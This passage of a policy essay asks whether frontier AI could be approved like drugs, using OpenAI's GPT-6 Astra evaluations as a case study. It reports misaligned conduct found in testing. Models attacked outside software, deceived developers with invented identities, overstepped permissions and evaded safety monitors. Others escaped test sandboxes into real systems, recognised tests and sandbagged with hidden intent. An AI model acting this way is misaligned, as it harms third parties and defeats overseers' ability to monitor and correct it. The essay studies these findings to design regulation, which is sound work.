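Identifying the responsible firm seemed easier in 2024, when training one of the most capable models cost more than $100 million and few companies could afford it. Carpenter and Ezell warned that cheaper methods might change this. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that competed with leading American ones. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for the underlying model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Even when a regulator knows who developed a model, another firm may build a product on it and choose the product's safeguards without the developer's expertise or information.

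Measuring the risk is harder still. Drug reviewers know where to look for most harms. Many drugs can damage the liver, for example, and doctors have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it leads to a transplant or death. People can name some harms from AI, such as an attack with a biological weapon, but lack good grounds for estimating their probability. AI may also cause harms that nobody has thought of.

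Developers often use red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, but they usually look for problems they have already imagined. Similarly, the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that a regulator should ban every model that could conceivably end the world, because it would also have to consider how people would respond to the danger.

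Testers have more tests than they did in 2024, but models have become better at recognising them. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use far better than chance, though not as well as people could.

A drug company would struggle to test a product in secret, and insurers usually won't pay for an unapproved one. But an AI developer can test a model on its own computers, repeat a test until it gets the result it wants, and not disclose the failures. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this secrecy with American banks, which report hundreds of figures every quarter. Government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

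The executive order that Trump revoked had also required some developers to report safety test results, so the United States lost one way to monitor those tests. Since August 2025, by contrast, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and document the results.

A regulator could still detect very large training runs, because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. Performing 10²⁶ operations would take 30,000 chips 39 days, even if each chip performed a quadrillion operations a second without a break. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests a register of advanced chips, which usually already have unique numbers. The regulator could also require cloud companies to identify customers who rent unusually large amounts of computing power. These measures would do little to stop a small group from modifying a published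 model, or to constrain a laboratory in a country that ignored the rules.

Carpenter and Ezell considered enforcement one of the two greatest obstacles to approving frontier models. The other, which they thought was perhaps more important, is that nobody has established which test results indicate a risk of catastrophe.

### A product with no single intended use

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a particular group of patients, but a general-purpose model has no such group. One person uses it to write code, another to get legal advice, and a third to plan a fraud.

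The balance between a model's benefits and harms can change with what people ask it, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model provides $1 of benefit each time someone asks for help with code, but its bad legal advice costs people an average of $20 per request. If two of every 100 requests are about the law and the rest are about code, the model does $58 more good than harm. If six are about the law, it does $26 more harm than good. A regulator's decision to approve the model could therefore be correct in January and out of date by June.

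Developers of general-purpose models can avoid making claims that a regulator could check. A drug company has to say which disease its product treats, but an AI developer can advertise a helpful assistant without promising that it will do any particular task well. The AI Now Institute criticizes AI policy for focusing on harms and rarely requiring proof of benefits. Without that proof, a regulator can't tell whether the benefits justify the risks.

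Approving each application separately would solve much of this problem. A company selling a legal assistant would have to show that the assistant gave good legal advice, and its success at writing code would be irrelevant. But many people use the general model directly, and some ask it for legal advice anyway.

The regulator could treat the model itself differently and set a limit on its most dangerous abilities, whatever its benefits. That would make sense for help with biological weapons, because benefits such as easier travel planning and faster programming could hardly compensate for an epidemic. A limit would be harder to justify for a dangerous ability that is also useful, such as finding faults in software, because the regulator would still have to compare the benefits with the harms.

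### Harm to people who never used the product

Most of a drug's risks fall on the patient who hopes to benefit from it. She can read the label, discuss it with her doctor and decide whether to take the drug. AI can harm people who never agreed to the risk, such as someone who loses their savings to a fraud written by AI.

An ordinary trial would probably miss harm that a few users do to other people. Suppose one user in 100,000 is a criminal who uses the model to defraud 500 people. A trial with 3,000 users would have about a 97 percent chance of including none of these criminals. If the company then sold the model to 100 million people, about 1,000 criminals would use it to defraud 500,000 victims.

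Even a much larger trial might give the wrong answer. Random assignment works when giving the product to one person doesn't affect people in the comparison group. A criminal with access to the model can defraud people in either group, so both groups might suffer equally and the model would appear harmless. Researchers could instead assign whole towns or countries to groups, but online fraud crosses those boundaries too.

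The victims also have no influence over the seller, because they were never its customers. Some legitimate uses raise the same problem. For example, a landlord may profit from software that saves him time even if it wrongly rejects good tenants. The AI Now Institute therefore wants regulators to measure benefits to society, not only the buyer's profit.

Carpenter and Ezell add that such harms make international agreement more important for AI than for medicine. A French ban on a dangerous drug protects most French patients, but a criminal in another country can still use an AI model banned in France to attack a French hospital. Countries would need at least common minimum requirements, or a way to detect dangerous development elsewhere.

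### Danger before sale

When a drug fails its trials, the company can shelve it with little risk that someone will steal it and use it to hurt people, because most failed drugs are useless or merely unpleasant. Dangerous viruses and some other laboratory materials are exceptions, and governments control them before anyone sells a product made from them.

An AI model can be dangerous as soon as it works. If a regulator rejected a model because it was too good at breaking into computers, criminals would have a reason to steal it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A rival can also imitate a model without stealing its weights, by training another model on many of its answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. Imitation is a greater risk after release because it requires access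 to the model's answers.

The developer's staff may also use an unreleased model for important work. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised internal use among the five main challenges for an approval system. A rule that applies only when a developer sells a model would not cover such use.

According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, premarket approval works for medical software with many uses because experts understand how the software could hurt people, and it can do so only after the company distributes it. The FDA can therefore prevent these harms by controlling distribution. A regulator of frontier models would have to begin earlier, perhaps by inspecting security before a large training run.

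The FDA reviews a company's plans before allowing a drug trial in people, which is a precedent for reviewing an AI developer's plans before training. But by that stage the drug company already has a substance and the results of laboratory tests, while the AI developer has only a plan. The regulator can check whether the developer's computers are secure, but it must rely on predictions of what the model will be able to do.

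*Certified Safe* recommends estimating a model's abilities at checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. If a developer predicted that its model would solve 20 percent of a set of hacking problems halfway through training, and it solved 45 percent, the regulator would learn that the developer's forecasts were unreliable while there was still time to pause training or improve security.

### The objections to licensing

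Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two American analysts who favour light regulation of technology, argued against an FDA for AI in 2023. In a passage that the AI Now Institute reprints, they call approval and related proposals "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". They fear that the United States would lose its lead in computing under such rules.

Some delay is probably unavoidable, but the regulator could do much of its work while the developer was still training the model. *Certified Safe* describes a process in which both sides agree on the requirements and experiments during training, so testing can begin as soon as the model is ready. The regulator could still become a bottleneck if it had too few qualified staff.

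Carpenter and Ezell note that the main expense of drug approval is the testing, not the agency's decision. Large AI developers already do some testing, so approval would add less to their costs than the full price of the required tests. The increase would be proportionally larger for small companies. Tests costing $20 million would add a fifth to the cost of a $100 million model but make a $5 million model five times as expensive.

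The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users. That would help competition, but a company's size is a poor guide to the danger of its model. A company with ten employees could publish weights that thousands of criminals download. A safer rule would require every developer to run cheap tests, and require expensive ones only if the model showed signs of a dangerous ability.

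Critics suspect that large companies support licensing because it would keep competitors out. Microsoft lobbied for a licensing scheme, and the AI Now Institute asks whether it would favour established firms. The institute also calls the FDA a clear example of regulation that hinders competition. The objection is serious because a regulator might come to prefer a concentrated market, since, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, it can supervise a few large companies more easily than hundreds of small ones.

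Powerful companies could influence the regulator. Over five years, about a quarter of the members of FDA advisory committees had conflicts of interest, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. AI regulators might also need to rent computers for their tests from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which sell AI. The institute recommends government computing facilities for outside evaluators, and an agency budget comparable to those of aviation and nuclear regulators.

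Libertarian critics would rather rely on lawsuits, professional duties and companies' own rules. Carpenter and Ezell reply that approval doesn't have to replace these, since drug companies need the FDA's permission and can still be sued. Lawsuits also can't make a company worth $10 billion pay for a $1 trillion disaster, so the company's investors may take risks they would avoid if they had to cover the full cost.

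In their 2023 essay "AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem", Neel Guha and colleagues at Stanford and other universities doubted whether governments could make disclosure, registration, licensing or auditing work, and warned that a policy might not address the harm that inspired it. Goals can also conflict. For example, allowing only a few companies to train powerful models might reduce misuse but give those companies more control over the technology.

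Carpenter and Ezell share many of these doubts about feasibility. But the same problems affect weaker rules. A government that registers AI models still has to define what counts as a model, find its developer and check that the information submitted is true. It needs these abilities to enforce even a reporting rule, and developing them would make licensing more practical.

### Free speech and the courts

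An American agency would also face challenges under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Developers decide what text to remove from training data and which answers to block. The AI Now Institute compares this to a social media company choosing which posts to allow. If courts treat those choices as speech, a law requiring government approval before release could look like censorship.

Free-speech claims have already limited the FDA's control over drug marketing. In 2012, a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a drug salesman who had promoted a medicine for unapproved uses, because it considered his statements protected speech. The AI Now Institute suggests that AI rules might be less vulnerable to such claims if they controlled the sale of a product instead of its marketing. They would also be easier to defend if the regulator tested whether a model could do things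 like break into a computer, and did not judge the political content of its answers.

Whether the First Amendment protects publishing a model's weights is a harder question. An appeals court held in 2000 that the amendment protects source code, though the government can still regulate that code. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and people can't read them as they read a program, so that ruling may not apply. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule, at an early stage of a lawsuit, that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

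Even a requirement to publish information could be challenged in court. The AI Now Institute discusses one such challenge, to a Texas law that requires social media companies to explain how they moderate posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, argued that courts should judge such requirements by a lenient standard that applies to factual and uncontroversial information. That standard would suit a report of a model's test results better than a statement about whether its answers were fair.

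Congress would have to write any law carefully. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ended a long-standing rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. If Congress told an AI agency to review "dangerous models" without saying who could define the term, judges might reject the agency's definition. The AI Now Institute therefore recommends giving the agency explicit authority to settle such details. That would reduce the risk, but courts could still decide that Congress had handed over too much of its own power.

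### Learning through experience

Carpenter and Ezell think these problems could become easier to solve as governments gain experience. The FDA took most of a century to develop its present system, which depended on advances in statistics and medicine that officials could not have mandated. Less demanding AI rules could give regulators similar experience. Regulators would learn from reporting requirements which firms were building models, and from incidents which tests had missed something important.

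Countries could also learn from one another. Britain created an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the United States, Japan and Canada followed with their own. If countries try different rules, some may adopt weak standards to attract developers, but that didn't happen with drugs in Europe, where requirements were once easier than in the United States and gradually became stricter. Carpenter and Ezell worry that requiring identical rules everywhere too soon would prevent such experiments.

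The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that the regulator learn from the approval process. At first, developers would mainly have to disclose information and let outsiders explore a model's risks. The regulator would set firmer standards as the tests improved. Developers would still have to show that their models were safe, even before everyone agreed on how to measure safety.

This gradual approach assumes that early mistakes will be survivable. After the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings, Congress could still pass a stronger drug law. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could create conditions that are hard to escape, and that the most severe risks may therefore call for stricter regulation from the start. They do not say how a regulator could apply strict rules before it had reliable tests.

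## GPT-6 Astra: what an approval body would have to assess

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it the most capable model it had made widely available. It also published a long account of its safety tests, so Astra is a good example of what a regulator could learn from existing tests. Federal officials reviewed some AI models before release in 2026, but OpenAI itself decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. Its leaders acted on the advice of an internal safety group, using a report that the company has published only in summary.

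Most of the evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers tests by the company and several outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). If OpenAI had submitted this evidence to an approval body, reviewers would have needed to know what Astra can do, how it behaves without supervision, how well its safeguards hold, whether someone could steal its weights, who may use it and for what, and how OpenAI would notice problems after release.

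### Dangerous capabilities

OpenAI grades dangerous abilities under its own rules, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the highest level in cybersecurity, called Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach it.

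Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of whether a model can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because Astra's training data may have described some of these flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead exploited a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

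OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack, and were not allowed to offer it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some security features. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the version people use. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before release, reported smaller successes. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's experts reported success against a hardened browser. The two groups may have meant different things by "hardened", but OpenAI's threshold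 depends on that word. Drug reviewers would want an agreed endpoint before testing began, such as a list of systems and how many of them a model must break into to count as Critical.

AISI published stronger evidence in December. It had built a simulated company network with modern protections and no deliberately planted way in, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Astra took over the network in all 11 completed runs, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12 of its own, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

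The network had no human defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, an official at Britain's cyber security agency cautions that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Still, 11 runs are enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, whereas a drug trial would need far more than 11 patients to show that the drug is safe.

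These tests mostly compare Astra with an older OpenAI model. A drug trial compares a drug with what patients would otherwise receive. The equivalent here would compare criminals who have Astra with criminals who have only their existing tools. Neither AISI nor OpenAI's published cyber tests measured how much the models would help a human attacker.

The evidence on biological weapons is more indirect. OpenAI cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so it relies mainly on questions about laboratory problems. The score is a surrogate endpoint, like the count of extra heartbeats in the arrhythmia trial. In one test, Astra answered 63 percent of the questions correctly, below the experts' mark of 80 percent. But it had refused many of them, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. Whether Astra passed the mark therefore depended on the scoring rule. OpenAI chose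 the more cautious rule, counting refusals as correct, as it had for earlier models. It gave Astra the same safeguards as other models that might help a novice make a known weapon.

OpenAI also asked whether Astra could help an expert create a new kind of biological threat. It introduced three new tests for this and set provisional thresholds after consulting 14 outside experts. Astra stayed below the thresholds on all three new tests and on an older one that OpenAI kept. OpenAI does not say whether it set the thresholds before it saw the scores. A drug company has to fix its main endpoint and its analysis in advance, so that it can't choose whichever make its results look best.

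### Behaviour without supervision

OpenAI and outside groups put Astra in situations where breaking a rule would help it finish a task. The table shows how often each model broke the rules. The first five rows come from OpenAI's system card and the last from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
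|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a veto from a safety monitor | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or an access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Caused unintended harm during office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data in a research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed an attack on outside software in a simulation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

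Astra did better than its predecessor in the first five tests and much worse in the last. In that test, which took place entirely in a simulation, AISI gave each model a difficult security challenge in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes tried to plant harmful code in software that other people relied on. It invented identities to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

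Astra often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval. In the results AISI gave OpenAI for the system card, Astra attacked outside software in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. The 12 percent rate is well below the 29.2 percent that AISI published later in September, so the two probably come from different versions of the test.

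As with Aduhelm's two conflicting trials, the good results do not cancel out the bad one. OpenAI published AISI's findings alongside its own but still described Astra as its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one most likely to act as its developers intend. That could be true on average, but a reviewer would also need to know which of these situations resemble ordinary use. There is also no agreed way to weigh an attack on other people's software against an unauthorised purchase.

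OpenAI's most realistic test used 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to its coding tool. Astra redid the last step of each task, while another AI model imitated the responses of the computer systems involved. A monitoring program flagged 34 of Astra's answers as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, someone asked Astra to find out why a program was sending duplicate notifications, and Astra found the program's secret key and used it to read the company's messages without asking. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 serious flags, although OpenAI cautions that outside customers use its models differently.

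Drug reviewers would also want to see a protocol written before the tests. OpenAI designed the test with the planted target after an incident in July, and it built others only after it finished training Astra. One advantage of building a test late is that the developer cannot have trained the model to pass it. Reviewers could get the same protection by writing the protocol themselves, keeping it secret from the developer, and publishing it with the results.

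### When a model recognises a test

An AI model can detect signs that it is being tested, such as an implausible company or a task that seems designed to elicit misbehavior, and may then behave better than it would in real use. A pill, by contrast, contains the same chemical in a trial as in a pharmacy, although doctors and patients may behave differently when they know they are in a study.

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust fumes on the road. An AI model can also behave differently when it is tested, even if nobody deliberately programmed it to, and its developer may not know.

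Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6 percent of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days to test the model. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere.

Running more tests doesn't solve the problem. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure would normally rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000. But if the model recognises 99 percent of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the failure rate could be as high as 1 in 10. If it recognises every test, even a billion tests without a failure would put no limit on the failure rate. The reviewer can't correct for this exactly, because a model may recognise a test without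 mentioning it.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's internet was simulated, and sometimes identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked other people's software only because it had correctly worked out that the software was fake, AISI's result is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real software. AISI thinks Astra might attack real software too, because other models caused earlier incidents after wrongly deciding that parts of a real environment were simulated. A model that mistakes the real world for a test could be more dangerous than one that never thinks about tests.

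### The strength of the safeguards

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests. The company also uses programs that scan conversations and block harmful answers, and it can restrict or ban accounts. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore such safeguards. On a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, without the scanning programs, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. On the most severe biological requests, Astra refused 98.2 percent and Sol refused 10.3 percent. This comparison favours Astra, because OpenAI's attack programs generated the prompts to defeat older models.

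An average refusal rate is also a poor endpoint for this purpose, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI tested repeated attempts separately, using attackers that changed their approach over several messages, and counted Astra as successful only if it resisted every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test.

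Outside groups tested the safeguards as well. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3 percent of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2 percent and allowed 99 percent, so the stricter safeguards also blocked more harmless requests. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks that would give an attacker serious help, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and the company says it has added defences against them.

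A reviewer would find it hard to decide whether this is good enough. The most useful measure would be how much time, money and skill a determined attacker needs to get dangerous help from the complete product. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, but no agreed scale existed when it released Astra.

### The security of the weights

Someone who stole Astra's weights could run the model without OpenAI's scanning programs or account bans, and could train it further to remove its refusals. All the safeguard results therefore hold only while OpenAI keeps the weights secure.

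OpenAI says it protects the model's weights by encrypting saved copies, limiting who can reach them, restricting what can leave its network, and watching for both outside attackers and suspicious staff. But it publishes no results from attempts to steal the weights. The FDA can send an inspector to a drug company's factory rather than rely on the company's description of it. OpenAI has good reason not to publish the details of its defences, but it could share them with a regulator in confidence, and the regulator could hire experts to attempt a theft.

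The regulator would also have to consider whether Astra could attack those defences from the inside. OpenAI gave Astra 22 challenges based on the kinds of software the company uses to contain its models. Astra broke through 10, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had broken through one. OpenAI points out that its real systems have further layers of protection behind this software. A reviewer should ask to see the same test run against all the layers together.

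### Restricted functions and prescription-only drugs

OpenAI gave users different levels of access. It began with a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT customers and software developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. Security professionals can apply for a less restricted version, called Daybreak Blue, by verifying their identity and adding extra security to their accounts. Accounts that look risky get a stricter version than normal.

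In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write an attack that demonstrates a flaw, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92 percent. People who defend computer systems need such attacks to find out which flaws are urgent. But Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5 percent of requests in a broader test of advanced cybersecurity tasks, because many of those tasks go beyond the defensive work it is meant for.

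This resembles the treatment of prescription-only drugs. Since 1951, US law has required a prescription for drugs that people can't use safely without a doctor's supervision. A regulator could approve Astra for general use but its attack functions only for verified defenders, requiring separate evidence for each approval.

But a doctor is supposed to be independent of the drug's maker, can lose their licence, and examines the patient. OpenAI makes the product, decides who qualifies to use it, and earns money from those users. A prescription also mainly protects the patient, whereas the limits on Astra protect other people from the user. The closest comparison is opioid painkillers, which patients may sell or doctors may prescribe too freely. The United States requires doctors who prescribe them to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration and pharmacies to keep records. An AI regulator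 could set the rules for verification and inspect the records, so that the seller did not alone control access.

Unlike a pharmacist, OpenAI can see how customers use the product and cut them off immediately. But a pharmacy keeps strong painkillers behind the counter, while the abilities that OpenAI restricts are still present in the model everyone uses. OpenAI recognises that someone could take over a verified user's account. To judge the restrictions, a reviewer would need an estimate of how often OpenAI's checks approve the wrong person, and OpenAI has not published one.

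### Monitoring after release

When Astra uses tools, a separate AI system reads its reasoning and actions for signs that Astra is exceeding its instructions. The system can pause or end a conversation if it finds something serious. It runs alongside Astra and does not check each step first, so Astra may do harm before the system stops it. It also cannot automatically pause some requests from software developers, because it has no way to link them into one conversation.

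OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists among its main findings that reading a model's reasoning has become less reliable. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers on purpose to questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide what it was doing. A monitor that could see only Astra's reasoning detected this on fewer than 11 percent of the affected questions, compared with nearly 100 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to do this secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This also weakens the tests of dangerous capabilities, since a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying to answer correctly. OpenAI has not reported that Astra gave wrong answers on purpose without being told to.

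Monitors that can also see the model's actions do better when those actions are obviously harmful. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor with full access caught it every time. The company expects such monitoring to add protection but relies mainly on the model behaving well. Its evidence of good behaviour comes largely from tests, and the model may have recognised many of them as tests.

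OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is well behaved. It does not say what the limit is. Drug reviewers would ask for a numerical limit and a deadline for the company to report whether it had stayed within that limit. They would also want the company to send its monitoring results, with the total number of tasks, to someone outside the company.

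### What outside testers could see

Drug companies, like OpenAI, test their own products, but the FDA receives their data and can inspect their trial sites. OpenAI decided how much access Astra's outside testers would have. AISI could not finish testing how well people could monitor Astra as an agent. AISI also received incomplete summaries of Astra's reasoning, with up to 80 percent missing in long cybersecurity tasks.

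In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside testers typically get days instead of weeks, and often can't verify the information they are given. The paper proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can only send requests and read the answers. At the middle level, they get substantial information about the model and can see some of its internal workings. At the highest, they can examine all of those workings and retrain the model to see what it is capable of. Astra fits both cases in which Charnock and colleagues suggest the highest level may be appropriate: a model much more capable than earlier ones, and a release that depends on the test results.

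Giving testers more access creates a risk that they will leak trade secrets or misuse a model that lacks safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk with secure connections, confidentiality agreements and limits on what each tester sees. Other industries already use these methods when inspectors handle sensitive information.

Testers may also hesitate to criticise a company that pays them. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, mention this conflict of interest and contrast AI testing with clinical trials, which have compulsory disclosure and independent audits. In their simulated market, keeping test questions secret brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most tests but widened the gap on a few. Secret questions can stop a developer from training its model on the answers, but they do not guarantee that the test measures the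 right thing.

### When testing harms outsiders

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. Later that month, Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations because of a mistake in how it set up its tests.

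Government testers have had the same problem. On 28 July, AISI was testing seven models on simulated networks, according to its account of the incident. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of the 122 runs, an AI agent acted against real people and organisations on the internet without permission. Giving the tests to an independent body would therefore not be enough to make them safe.

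Before a company can test a new drug on people in the United States, it needs permission from the FDA and approval from an ethics committee called an institutional review board. The board must have at least five members, including someone who is not a scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. It checks that the risks are reasonable compared with the expected benefits. It also checks that volunteers will understand what they are agreeing to, whereas the staff of Hugging Face had not agreed to anything.

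Research on genetically engineered organisms is a closer comparison, because an organism that escapes could harm people who have no part in the experiment. Institutions that receive federal money for such research must have a biosafety committee, with at least two outside members who represent the surrounding community. The committee reviews how the laboratory will contain the organism. A similar committee for AI could check that the test environment is cut off from the internet, that someone who can stop the test is watching it, and that the testers know whom to warn if an agent escapes.

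Such reviews could delay safety research, including tests that would reveal a danger before release. Ethics boards already reduce these delays by reviewing low-risk studies quickly or exempting them. An AI committee could do the same for a model that only answers written questions and save its full review for agents that may be able to attack other computers.

Stricter containment can also make a test less informative. AISI's September test of Astra could not hurt anyone because other AI models simulated the whole internet, but Astra noticed flaws in the simulation, which made the results harder to interpret. A test on the real internet would be more convincing but more dangerous. Drug companies face a similar choice between testing on animals and testing on people, and they start human trials with a few volunteers at low doses. A developer could likewise start with a few real tasks in which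 mistakes are easy to undo, and give the agent more freedom only if those go well.

### Safety cases

A regulator that relied on a fixed list of tests would have to keep replacing them. OpenAI retired two of its older cybersecurity tests for Astra because models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. It also retired a biology test, partly because some versions of the model had used the name of a computer setting to work out how many answers were correct.

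The alternative is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The developer divides that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Each platform is different, so regulators wanted operators to identify the dangers specific to their own and explain how they controlled them.

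Suppose OpenAI had to argue that public access to Astra would not lead to a disastrous cyberattack. For a weaker model, it could argue that the model was incapable of helping with one, but Astra has reached the Critical level. The case would have to rest on several other claims:

- Attackers cannot get past the safeguards without more effort than the help is worth.
- Astra will not start such an attack by itself.
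- Nobody can steal the weights.
- OpenAI will notice a serious failure in time to stop it.

Setting out the argument this way shows a reviewer where the evidence is weakest. OpenAI has many results for the first claim and conflicting results for the second. It has published a description but no test for the third, and its own experiments cast some doubt on the fourth. If the argument needs all four claims, and the reviewer is 90 percent confident in each with independent errors, it has about a 66 percent chance of being sound. Good monitoring could make up for an imperfect safeguard, so not every claim has to be certain, but the developer would have to explain which claims could be false without making the model unsafe.

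In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training continues. It had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and kept a larger training run on hold until 28 August, when it decided that its new security measures were adequate. Under a compulsory system, it could have had to persuade someone else before restarting. A safety case would depend on forecasts of the model's abilities, and AISI's failed prediction about its own test network shows that experts can misjudge these badly.

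A safety case also gives the developer wide freedom to choose favourable evidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

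Reviewers therefore need to look for the best argument against the developer's case. For example, OpenAI infers from its experiments that Astra probably can't hide complicated reasoning inside ordinary text. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that inference and argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as good news may be a warning sign. A regulator could hire critics like this, give them the underlying data, and require the developer to answer them before selling the model.

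## The US government's pre-release review of AI models in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws, some of them decades old, in widely used software. Anthropic judged it too risky for general release and shared it with a limited group of companies and institutions. The Trump administration had opposed most regulation of AI, but then began to consider vetting new models before they reached the market. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

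Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went further on 6 May, telling Fox Business that the administration was studying an order under which models that might create security risks would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order*. Taken literally, that would hold these models to the rule Congress set for drugs in 1962, which requires proof before sale.

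Other officials backed away from the idea. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI", according to TechCentral. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that even officials' May draft of the order ruled out mandatory approval. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but put it off because he disliked "certain aspects". Trump had reportedly taken calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14, and the final version allowed 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

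### The terms of the June order

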